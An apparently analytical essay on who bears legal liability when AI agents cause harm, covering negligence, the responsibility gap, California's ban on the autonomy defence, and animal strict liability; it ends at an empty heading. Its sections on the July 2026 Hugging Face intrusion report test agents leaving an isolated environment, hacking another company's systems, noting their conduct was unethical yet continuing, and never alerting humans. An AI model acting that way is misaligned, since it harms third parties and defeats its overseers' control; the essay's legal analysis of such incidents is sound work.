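# Legal responsibility for what AI agents do, without deciding whether they are moral agents

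## Moral agency, legal personhood and liability are three questions

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. Courts have long held employers liable for crashes their drivers caused and owners liable for bites by their dogs, without having to establish whether the dog understood what it did. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using software or placing orders, with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent does damage, people ask whether it is "responsible", a word that covers three questions with separate answers.

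Moral agency is about whether something can understand moral reasons, act on them and so deserve blame. Legal personhood is about whether it can hold rights and duties in its own name, so that it can own a house or appear in court as a defendant. Liability is about who pays for the harm. Writers on AI fairly often conflate these questions. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of 21 papers, Raji and Bashir (2026) find two approaches in the literature and describe one as "moral agency, as an agent of a particular principal". A principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts, so the label combines a claim about blame with a fact about who works for whom. Acting for a principal, as a travel agent does, doesn't show whether an agent can understand moral reasons or act on them.

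### A child, a dog and a company

A four-year-old who scratches a neighbour's car is a legal person and can inherit property, but does not deserve blame in any serious sense. In common-law countries (England, the United States and others whose private law grew out of court decisions), the parents generally have to pay for the damage only if they supervised the child carelessly. Otherwise the neighbour usually bears the loss. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes an army officer who arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. Few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer, who armed the child knowing that events might go wrong beyond anyone's control.

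According to the same chapter, dogs feel pain and pleasure, yet we do not hold them responsible when they tip over a vase with their tail. Dogs are not legal persons either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes most legal systems as dividing the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. If an object causes harm, the law traces the harm to a subject, for instance through no-fault liability for owned animals or product liability for manufactured goods. If there is no such subject, the event counts as an "act of god". According to the paper's survey, AI systems are objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter.

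A company is a legal person because the law made it one, whereas the law recognises human beings as persons who already exist. A company owns property and pays its debts from its own assets. Philosophers still argue about whether it can deserve blame, and ordinary people seem doubtful. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher recalls that fining the banks after the 2008 financial crisis did not satisfy the public, which wanted individual bankers punished. Legal personhood did not always bring liability, either. Medieval church lawyers treated a monastery as a person, which let it hold property, but held that it could not commit a wrong because it had no soul, so responsibility for wrongs stayed with its members.

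So the law can treat a thing as a legal person without making it liable, and can hold someone liable for harm caused by a thing that is not a legal person. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, concludes from this history that legislators and courts extended personhood for practical purposes, not to reward moral agency, and that they can settle who is liable for AI without making it a legal person. Some scholars propose legal personhood for AI systems, but victims can seek compensation before that debate is settled.

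### The purchasing agent

A simple case makes the rules easier to compare. A manufacturing firm deploys a purchasing agent built on another company's model. The company that built the model is the developer, the manufacturing firm is the deployer, and the employee who gives the agent a task is the user. The user tells the agent to obtain a batch of scarce parts. The agent enters a supplier's computer system without anyone's instruction or the supplier's permission, and the supplier loses $2 million as a result.

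These facts don't show whether anybody was careless. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly or hardly at all, and the firm may have given the agent far more access than it needed. The story is also plausible. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and hacked into the platform Hugging Face, surprising the people who had made them.

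The supplier would normally bring a civil case on its own behalf. In criminal law, the state always brings the case and punishes the guilty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* (2003). Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, but the purchasing agent's user wanted parts and never intended a break-in. The agent cannot answer for the crime because, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the law treats an AI as lacking personhood, intent or capacity. A prosecutor would therefore need to find a human who was at least reckless.

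Civil law requires less. Negligence is a standard claim in tort, the branch of civil law that deals with wrongs outside contracts. It makes a defendant liable for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. The supplier has to prove several things.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the supplier a duty to take care. This is seldom the hard part for manufacturers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) Britain's highest court held that they owe care even to a consumer who did not buy the product.
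- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of reasonable care. Did the firm limit the agent to its own systems? Did anyone watch what it was doing?
- **Causation.** The breach made the difference. If the agent would have got in even under close monitoring, the failure to monitor caused nothing.
- **Foreseeability.** A reasonable person in the defendant's place would have seen this sort of harm coming.

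Courts in many places also resist negligence claims for purely financial loss, a hurdle the example leaves aside.

Danaher, following the law professor Ryan Calo, argues that the problem with learning machines is foreseeability, because they do things their makers did not anticipate. But whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would enter this supplier's system by this route, but after July 2026 a developer would have a hard time calling it unimaginable that an agent with network access and a difficult goal might go somewhere it should not. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the same point about self-driving cars: a user cannot predict the car's decisions but knows that cars hit cyclists.

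Strict liability removes the question of breach. The supplier would need to show that the defendant falls under the rule and that the harm followed, and proof of reasonable care would be no defense. Vicarious liability similarly makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that another committed, however careful the employer was. Both are ordinary parts of tort law. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a casebook chapter, reports the argument that negligence rose partly because legislators wanted to protect businesses from stricter rules. If that is right, the fault requirement was itself a policy choice rather than a natural default.

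### What liability is for

Which rule to choose depends on what one wants from it, and the usual aims make very different demands on the defendant's character.

Compensation is the least demanding purpose of liability. The supplier needs $2 million from somebody who has it, and a public insurance fund would do as well as a wrongdoer. Deterrence requires slightly more, because whoever pays must act differently as a result. A developer can do this by spending more on testing, whether or not it did anything wrong last time. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that prevention may not require anyone to punish, because a programmer can repair the system. That is true but incomplete, since somebody has to be willing to pay the programmer, and liability is one reason to do so.

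Corrective justice is the idea that whoever wrongs another must repair the loss. On this view it matters who pays, so compensation from an insurance fund is not enough. Legal scholars have disagreed for decades over whether corrective justice or deterrence is the true purpose of tort law. Hershovitz (2010), in *Harry Potter and the Trouble with Tort Theory*, describes the two camps as economists, who think tort law promotes efficient spending on safety, and philosophers, who think it serves corrective justice. Corrective justice requires a wrong, but a legal wrong can require much less than moral blame. A clumsy driver who tries their best but still drives worse than a reasonable person would must pay for the harm they cause. Strict liability fits corrective justice less well, because the payer may have done nothing wrong even by that standard.

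The remaining aim is condemnation, the public statement that somebody did wrong and deserves censure. It is the one that plainly requires a blameworthy actor. Danaher thinks the actor must have acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and that ordinary carelessness is not enough.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that AI upsets all this is two decades old. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), was writing about adaptive lifts and robot pets, but the reasoning carries over to agents easily enough:

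1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine somebody has that control. The operator answers for it while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour as it goes, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict or control what it will do in a given case.
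4. Therefore, for a growing class of machine actions, no human is justly responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.
6. Therefore society faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The argument also assumes that the machine cannot bear the responsibility itself. One of Matthias's cases is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters since installation. Better engineering would not remove the problem entirely, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

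A purchasing agent can surprise its makers even if it doesn't learn while in use, because it receives a goal in a sentence and works out the steps itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) stresses how far such a system can stray from its instructions, and argues that existing legal frameworks do not provide for a partly autonomous non-person that creates risk independently.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is in his first footnote, where he says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. Premise 1 is plausible for blame, but the law of liability doesn't work that way, since a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they had no control over. Matthias makes the same mistake in another footnote, where he dismisses the statistical answer, that 97% of lifts might run within 1% of their best performance, as no use to the responsibility question. He is right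 if the question is whom to resent, but that figure is most of what an insurer needs to set a premium.

### Paying without blame

Danaher, who believes there is a different kind of gap, grants that this one can be filled. Strict and vicarious liability would remove the need to prove foreseeability, and a social insurance fund could cover any harm they missed. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the argument more thoroughly by separating blame, the duty to pay damages, and punishment. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her, because she was careless before it left. Königs adds that even if its autonomy did remove her blame, it might still be just to make her pay damages.

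*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* draws a parallel with a driver who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because they took the risk. So premise 1 looks too strong even for blame, because control over the decision to take the risk is often enough. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators.

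The remaining case is one where everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. Königs complains that people who believe in the gap have never specified when it arises, and this seems the most likely case. If the developer and the firm were both careful, the supplier collects nothing under a negligence rule. This is a real liability gap, but it results from the choice of rule. A legislature could close it by making either the developer or the firm strictly liable, without learning anything new about machine minds.

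Other apparent gaps are shortages of evidence. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a separate term for cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. The causes included an open door, an unstable ship and the failings of many people, and investigators had to work out how much blame each person bore. Agents could make this harder. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar that one agent might split a task among thousands of subagents, making it difficult for any human to reconstruct the chain of decisions. A liability rule that doesn't require finding where in the chain someone was careless is clearly attractive in such cases.

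All of this addresses compensation, which some critics think is only part of the problem. Danaher is concerned with a gap in retribution. He cites experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley in which people punished in proportion to wrongdoing and blameworthiness, even when they claimed to favour deterrence. He argues that robots will cause harms that make people want to punish someone, but that robots lack the capacities that would make them appropriate targets. Their makers will often have been neither malicious nor reckless, and any remaining blame will be spread thinly across a large team. Strict liability compensates the victim but does not satisfy the desire for retribution.

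Danaher's objection concerns criminal punishment, but a version of it also arises in civil law. Hershovitz (2017), in *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs*, argues that tort liability expresses the judgment that the defendant wronged the plaintiff, and that victims need this to vindicate their social standing. A review in the online law journal Jotwell recounts one of his cases, in which Alcorn spat in Mitchell's face to degrade him, and the damages let Mitchell answer the insult. Asaro, in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, likewise holds that legal liability and culpability are closely tied to moral responsibility. If they are right, a $2 million judgment against a firm that took every care either falsely implies that the firm wronged the plaintiff or implies no wrong at all, in which case it falls short of tort liability as Hershovitz understands it.

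This objection has little force in the case of the purchasing agent. Spitting in someone's face is an insult because the person means it, but nobody meant anything by the intrusion. If the developer or the firm was careless, a court can condemn that real human failing. The objection has more force when people die. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* suggests that a community can honour the dead in other ways, such as a funeral, though a family that wanted a culprit may find this a poor substitute. Königs replies that the law should not cater to retributive desires. Danaher worries that these desires will persist, and that people who can find nobody deserving of blame may pick a scapegoat. A careful firm that pays under a strict liability rule is an easy scapegoat if the public takes payment as an admission of guilt.

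## California's ban on blaming the AI, and the suits over the Hugging Face intrusion

Before a court considers whether the purchasing agent's deployer was careless, the firm might argue that it did not cause the loss because the agent broke into the supplier's system by itself. This is the autonomy defence, the argument that a defendant is not liable because its AI caused the harm on its own. It turns Matthias's responsibility gap into a legal argument. California has banned the defence since 1 January 2026, and a lawsuit over OpenAI's agents already relies on the ban.

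### Section 1714.46, clause by clause

Subdivision (a) of California Civil Code section 1714.46 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system "that varies in its level of autonomy" and that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. This definition covers a great deal of software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), listed search engines and social media algorithms alongside the most advanced models. Because the definition covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, a supplier suing over the purchasing agent would not have to prove that the agent was autonomous enough to count as artificial intelligence.

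When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, subdivision (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the purchasing example, the ban covers the model's developer and the firm and employee who used the model. It would also cover a contractor that modified the model by training it further for purchasing work. The committee read the ban as applying to any civil action, whatever the type of wrong.

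Subdivision (c) lists what a defendant may still present:

- any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability";
- other evidence about the comparative fault of another person or entity, meaning that party's share of the blame.

The first item is worded a little oddly, because a defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, such as that the plaintiff sued too late, whereas in a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove causation and foreseeability. But its purpose is clear enough. The firm can still argue that its own conduct made no difference, or that no reasonable company would have foreseen the harm.

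The line between the banned argument and the permitted one is harder to draw. If a firm's agent is sent to buy parts and breaks into a supplier's computers, the firm can't argue that the agent chose to break in and the firm didn't, but it can argue that no reasonable company would expect such an agent to do that. Yet the firm would support both arguments with much the same evidence, the agent's logs and its record in testing. Because the permitted argument is about what people could have known, the supplier can answer it with evidence that agents had done this kind of thing before.

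The ban's effect on arguments about causation is less clear. Tort law sometimes excuses a careless party when an independent and unexpected event, called a superseding cause, comes between the carelessness and the harm. A developer could argue that the agent's own decision was such an event. Subdivision (c) protects arguments about causation, but this one is nearly word for word the argument that subdivision (b) forbids. The sensible reading is probably that a developer may point to an outsider who hijacked the agent, but not to the agent's choice alone. Otherwise developers could avoid the ban by rewording the forbidden defense as an argument about causation.

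### How subdivision (c) got there

AB 316, the bill that became section 1714.46, had no subdivision (c) when the legislature's committees considered it in May and June 2025. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that the ban risked creating strict liability for any harm associated with AI by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Committee staff rejected this, writing that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability, let alone impose strict liability".

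By June the objection was narrower. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, also titled *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim. But they worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it bore on causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of others. The legislature amended the bill after the committee's hearing, and the enacted subdivision (c) names those three subjects, so its text largely meets their objection.

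The amendment also makes the early analyses unreliable guides to the law. In May the Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that an AI's autonomy might prompt defendants to argue that the AI acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability, so the May analysis overstates what the statute does.

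Opponents of the bill predicted many lawsuits. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned the Assembly committee of "a flood of torts against AI companies", and TechNet expected frivolous claims. The committees' staff expected far fewer. The Senate committee found no examples of a defendant winning by blaming the AI. The Assembly committee called the defence theoretical, and said that apparently nobody had used it in California and that it would be unlikely to succeed. Even a supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wrote that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

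One of the ban's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, supported it to avoid decades of litigation over a basic question, and complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to ordinary product liability law. Assembly staff touched on a better reason when they predicted cases where nobody could trace an AI's action to a human design choice. If the autonomy defence worked in those cases, the developer that supervised its agents least would have the best claim that they had acted alone, and courts would be rewarding the lax supervision they ought to discourage.

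### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The committees' one example of the defence came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, to book a full-fare ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy required passengers to request the discount before they flew. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, and in 2024 won $812.02 in damages and tribunal fees.

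Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity. He called it "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Most retellings attribute the "separate legal entity" phrase to Air Canada, as does a BBC report that the Senate committee repeated, but in the decision, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, the phrase is Rivers's. The airline's actual argument was arguably stranger than the one attributed to it, since companies are regularly held responsible for what their human representatives tell customers.

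Rejecting the separate-entity argument was not enough to make Air Canada liable. Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline was negligent in giving it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Moffatt won on this ground, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. If the airline had taken such care, Moffatt would have lost on this ground even though the chatbot was wrong.

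The British Columbia tribunal decided the case in the same two steps that a court would follow under section 1714.46. It first refused to treat the company as separate from its software, and then asked whether the company had broken a rule. The tribunal is a small one, and its decision does not bind courts in California or anywhere else.

### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned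 what had happened only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, puts the number of agents at about 700. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes LASST's version of events, which draws heavily on two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR, a research nonprofit. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model without the filters that normally stop its public models from hacking. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May. It says OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The intrusion into Hugging Face took place on 10 and 11 July.

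Those dates matter more for liability than the agents' methods do. If the dates are right, OpenAI had at least one serious warning before the harm occurred, so it would be very hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

LASST, citing METR, alleges that the reasoning some agents wrote out as they worked described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and that no agent tried to alert a human. This is weak evidence that they were moral agents who knew better, because a model trained on human writing can produce the word "unethical" without understanding moral reasons, and these agents carried on regardless. The written reasoning is more useful as evidence about OpenAI. If a company's systems write down that they are breaking the rules, the company can monitor that reasoning, and a plaintiff can ask why nobody was reading it.

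### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST claims both that the agents "knowingly" entered and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the entry with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. Whether software can supply a company's knowledge depends on the rules for attributing knowledge to corporations.

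LASST cites section 1714.46 to preempt the defense that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. It argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the AI. That is not enough to make OpenAI liable. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from avoiding liability by arguing that its agents acted alone, but LASST still has to prove each element of the computer crime statute, including knowledge.

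LASST's other difficulty is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST, which makes Hugging Face the obvious plaintiff. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that his group went ahead because Hugging Face was taking no action, for what he called "structural reasons". He may have a point, since a firm that operates among much larger AI companies has reasons not to sue one, but liability can deter a developer only if somebody is willing to sue.

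LASST sued instead under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful or unfair business practices, including violations of other statutes. A private plaintiff must still have suffered a loss of its own. LASST claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public on the incident. This claim has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court held that staff time an organisation spends responding to a threat to its mission can be enough, provided it did not spend the time preparing the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can reply that explaining AI incidents to regulators is LASST's ordinary work, and that no project suffered much.

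LASST may have to rely on the same lost hours both to establish its right to sue and to invoke the ban. Section 1714.46 applies where the AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", here LASST. If a court decides that the lost hours were LASST's own choice rather than a harm OpenAI caused, LASST could lose both the right to sue and the protection of the ban.

LASST is seeking injunctions rather than damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not give private plaintiffs. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. But the word "knowingly" could limit its effect, because the order would do little about agents that intrude without the company's knowledge, which is what OpenAI says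 happened in July. LASST also asks for a broader order against unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, which might be more effective.

OpenAI called Hugging Face "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". It did not, in that statement, blame the agents.

### The Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the same two OpenAI entities, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The state does not need an injury of its own to sue under that law, so his suit does not face the question of injury that LASST's does.

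The Attorney General's complaint is designed to rule out the defence that the agents acted autonomously. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The wrongful acts he alleges are human decisions. He says OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had got out. Meanwhile, it allegedly assured the public that it tested under strict control. If he can prove this, the agents' own decisions hardly matter.

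Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If those incidents came before the intrusion, they would be strong evidence that it was foreseeable. But the complaint's introduction doesn't give their dates or say how serious they were, and some may have happened after July. Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give details and answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

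His second legal theory is public nuisance, which covers interference with something the public shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. An attack on one private company, now over, doesn't fit that definition easily. Bonta argues that the danger continues. He points to similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases holding health information, and claims that almost anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk. California courts have applied nuisance very broadly before, holding paint companies liable for lead paint in homes decades after they had promoted it. A judge would still have to decide whether a risk of future escapes is enough of an interference.

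*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants restitution for those who lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each responsible defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of that size. The total could be far larger if a court counted a violation for each customer that a misleading statement reached. Even so, OpenAI probably has more reason to fear an order to change how it tests, and the surrender of profits that Boone says Bonta is also seeking.

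OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. The point about other labs is relevant but not a complete answer, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. An American court held this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that went to sea without radios.

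Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, with LASST's Whitmer among their lawyers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Florida's Attorney General, who had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to block it from developing models without independent oversight. Pennsylvania's Attorney General joined a coalition demanding more information from OpenAI.

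### What a plaintiff still needs

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, Section 1714.46 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted alone. Hugging Face would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and foreseeability, as the supplier would in the purchasing example. If the allegations about missing filters and missed warnings are true, it would have a strong case, and probably would have had one in 2025 too.

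If OpenAI had instead sealed the test environment as well as anyone knew how, watched it around the clock and shut everything down at the first sign of trouble, but the agents had got through anyway, Hugging Face would lose its negligence claim even though the ban would still apply. The statute does not change the liability gap that remains when everyone was careful. Existing rules, such as those for dangerous animals, employees' wrongs and defective products, might close that gap, but section 1714.46 does not apply any of them to AI agents. A court or legislature would have to decide that one fits.

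### Does it matter that this was a test?

OpenAI, not a customer, was running the agents that entered Hugging Face, using its own model inside its own research environment. Even officials have blurred this distinction. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Attorney General Sunday's office says the coalition objects to a model that OpenAI "released", while California's complaint is about experimental models that should have stayed inside OpenAI.

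The difference doesn't matter under section 1714.46, which covers anyone who developed or used the AI and does not mention sale or release. Negligence doesn't depend on having customers either, since a chemical company owes its neighbours a duty of care whether an explosion happens in its factory or its laboratory. The difference could matter a good deal under product liability, which traditionally concerns goods that a maker has put on the market.

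A test makes the plaintiff's case easier in some ways. With the purchasing agent, the developer can blame the firm for giving the agent too much access, and the firm can blame the developer for the model. OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, so it has nobody obvious to share the blame with, unless it argues that Hugging Face's own security was poor. OpenAI also chose the tasks, removed the filters and controlled the monitoring. Hugging Face had not agreed to the risk and had no chance to refuse it.

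The best argument against heavy liability for testing is that developers need tests to find out what their models will do, and they cannot measure a dangerous ability while a filter suppresses it. A developer facing such liability might run fewer tests and discover the same behaviour after release, when far more people are exposed. That risk is real, but it counts mainly against a rule that penalises testing itself. Bonta's complaint is about testing dangerous models in a poorly contained and poorly monitored environment, which a developer can fix while still running the test.

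## Animals: strict liability for the keeper

A horse owner in England can fence a field properly and still have to pay when the horse gets out and hits a car. The law on animals therefore already covers cases where everyone was careful and harm happened anyway, which section 1714.46 leaves open for AI. The English rule is in the *Animals Act 1971*, which replaced a complicated set of judge-made rules. The American equivalent is in sections 22 and 23 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but do not have to.

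### Who pays, and when

Under the Act, the animal's keeper pays. A keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession, and the head of a household is also the keeper of an animal belonging to a child under 16 in that household. An owner whose animal escapes remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. A passer-by who catches a stray to return it does not become a keeper.

An animal can have several keepers. *Liability for animals*, a textbook chapter (Mulheron, 2016), describes the case of Shirley Flack, who exercised another woman's horse about three times a week. The horse bolted at a tractor and threw her, and she died two days later. The court treated her as a keeper, but her estate could still sue the owner, who knew that the horse was afraid of farm machinery.

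What the victim must prove depends on the species. Section 2(1) covers dangerous species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. This includes tigers but not horses. A tiger's keeper is liable for any damage it causes, even if the keeper took every precaution or did not know that tigers were dangerous.

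Section 2(2) covers every other species, and here the victim must prove three things:

1. The damage was of a kind that this animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
2. That likelihood came from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that the species normally shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
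3. The keeper knew of the characteristic. If an employee in charge of the animal knew of it, that counts as the keeper's knowledge.

One judge called this wording "grotesque", but the cases make it clearer. A dog that habitually attacked people carrying handbags had an unusual characteristic. A mother dog that bites strangers while she has puppies is behaving normally for the circumstances, and her keeper is liable if he knows that such dogs do this. In a Leeds park, a Great Dane weighing nearly 80 kilograms bounded into a runner and broke his ankle. The dog had never jumped up at anyone before, and the runner lost his claim.

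The Act gives the keeper few defences. The keeper is not liable if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, and is usually not liable if the victim was trespassing. It is not a defence that an outsider provoked the animal or let it out.

Sections 22 and 23 of the Restatement divide animals in much the same way. The owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does. The owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category. The American rule is stricter than the English one for owners who ignore warning signs, because English law requires actual knowledge, but more lenient when an animal does something that its whole species does under stress. Some legislatures have dropped the knowledge requirement for dogs. In California,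 a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the dog had never shown viciousness.

### A tame elephant and a frightened horse

*Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), a Queen's Bench Division case, predates the Act but applied the same strict rule to dangerous species. A married couple, both very short, were on show in a funfair booth that the circus elephants walked past. Somebody brought a dog into the booth, against the circus's rules. The dog irritated a tame Burmese elephant, which knocked the booth down and injured the wife. Judge Patrick Devlin held the circus liable. Because elephants are dangerous as a class, it did not matter that this one was good-tempered or that an outsider had brought the dog. Devlin said that an animal's friendly intentions would also be irrelevant if a person woke to find an escaped tiger on the bed and had a heart attack.

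The leading case on normally harmless animals is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home one night in August 1996 when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. According to the judgment, three horses had panicked, pushed through an electric fence and a wooden one, and fled for about a mile. Nobody found out what had frightened them.

In the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley & Anor* (2001), Lady Justice Hale held the horses' owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, strictly liable even though the horses had behaved as any terrified horse would. The Henleys had not been negligent, because the trial judge found their fencing adequate. Horses do not normally crash through fences, but they do when something terrifies them, and Susan Henley agreed that she knew this. She could be liable without knowing that anything had frightened her horses that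 night. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the decision by three votes to two.

Liability in neither case depended on whether the animal was to blame. Only the keeper's state of mind mattered in *Mirvahedy*, and no one's mattered in *Behrens*. Hale quoted the Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, to explain why keepers are strictly liable. The Commission reasoned that a person who keeps a dangerous animal creates a special risk and can insure against it more easily than a potential victim can. That is a policy judgment, and three other law reform bodies, one British, one Scottish and one Australian, had recommended relying on negligence instead.

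### Forfeiting the thing that did it

The older English law of deodand was directed at the animal or object itself, at least on paper. Anything that killed a person was forfeited to the Crown, although in practice a jury usually valued it and the owner paid that sum. After a train crash at Sonning killed several labourers in 1841, the jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, the same year it gave families a right to sue when someone's wrongful act killed a relative.

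In Roman law, an owner whose slave or animal did damage had to either pay for it or hand over the slave or animal, an option called noxal surrender. The same rule applied to both, although a slave could understand right and wrong and an animal could not. The jurist Ulpian wrote that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason, but its owner was still liable.

Surrender capped the owner's loss at the value of the slave or animal, but that cap makes little sense for AI agents. A firm could hand over one copy of its purchasing agent and start another the same day. Forfeiting the underlying model, by contrast, could cost the developer far more than the supplier's $2 million and would cut off every other customer.

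### How far an AI agent resembles an animal

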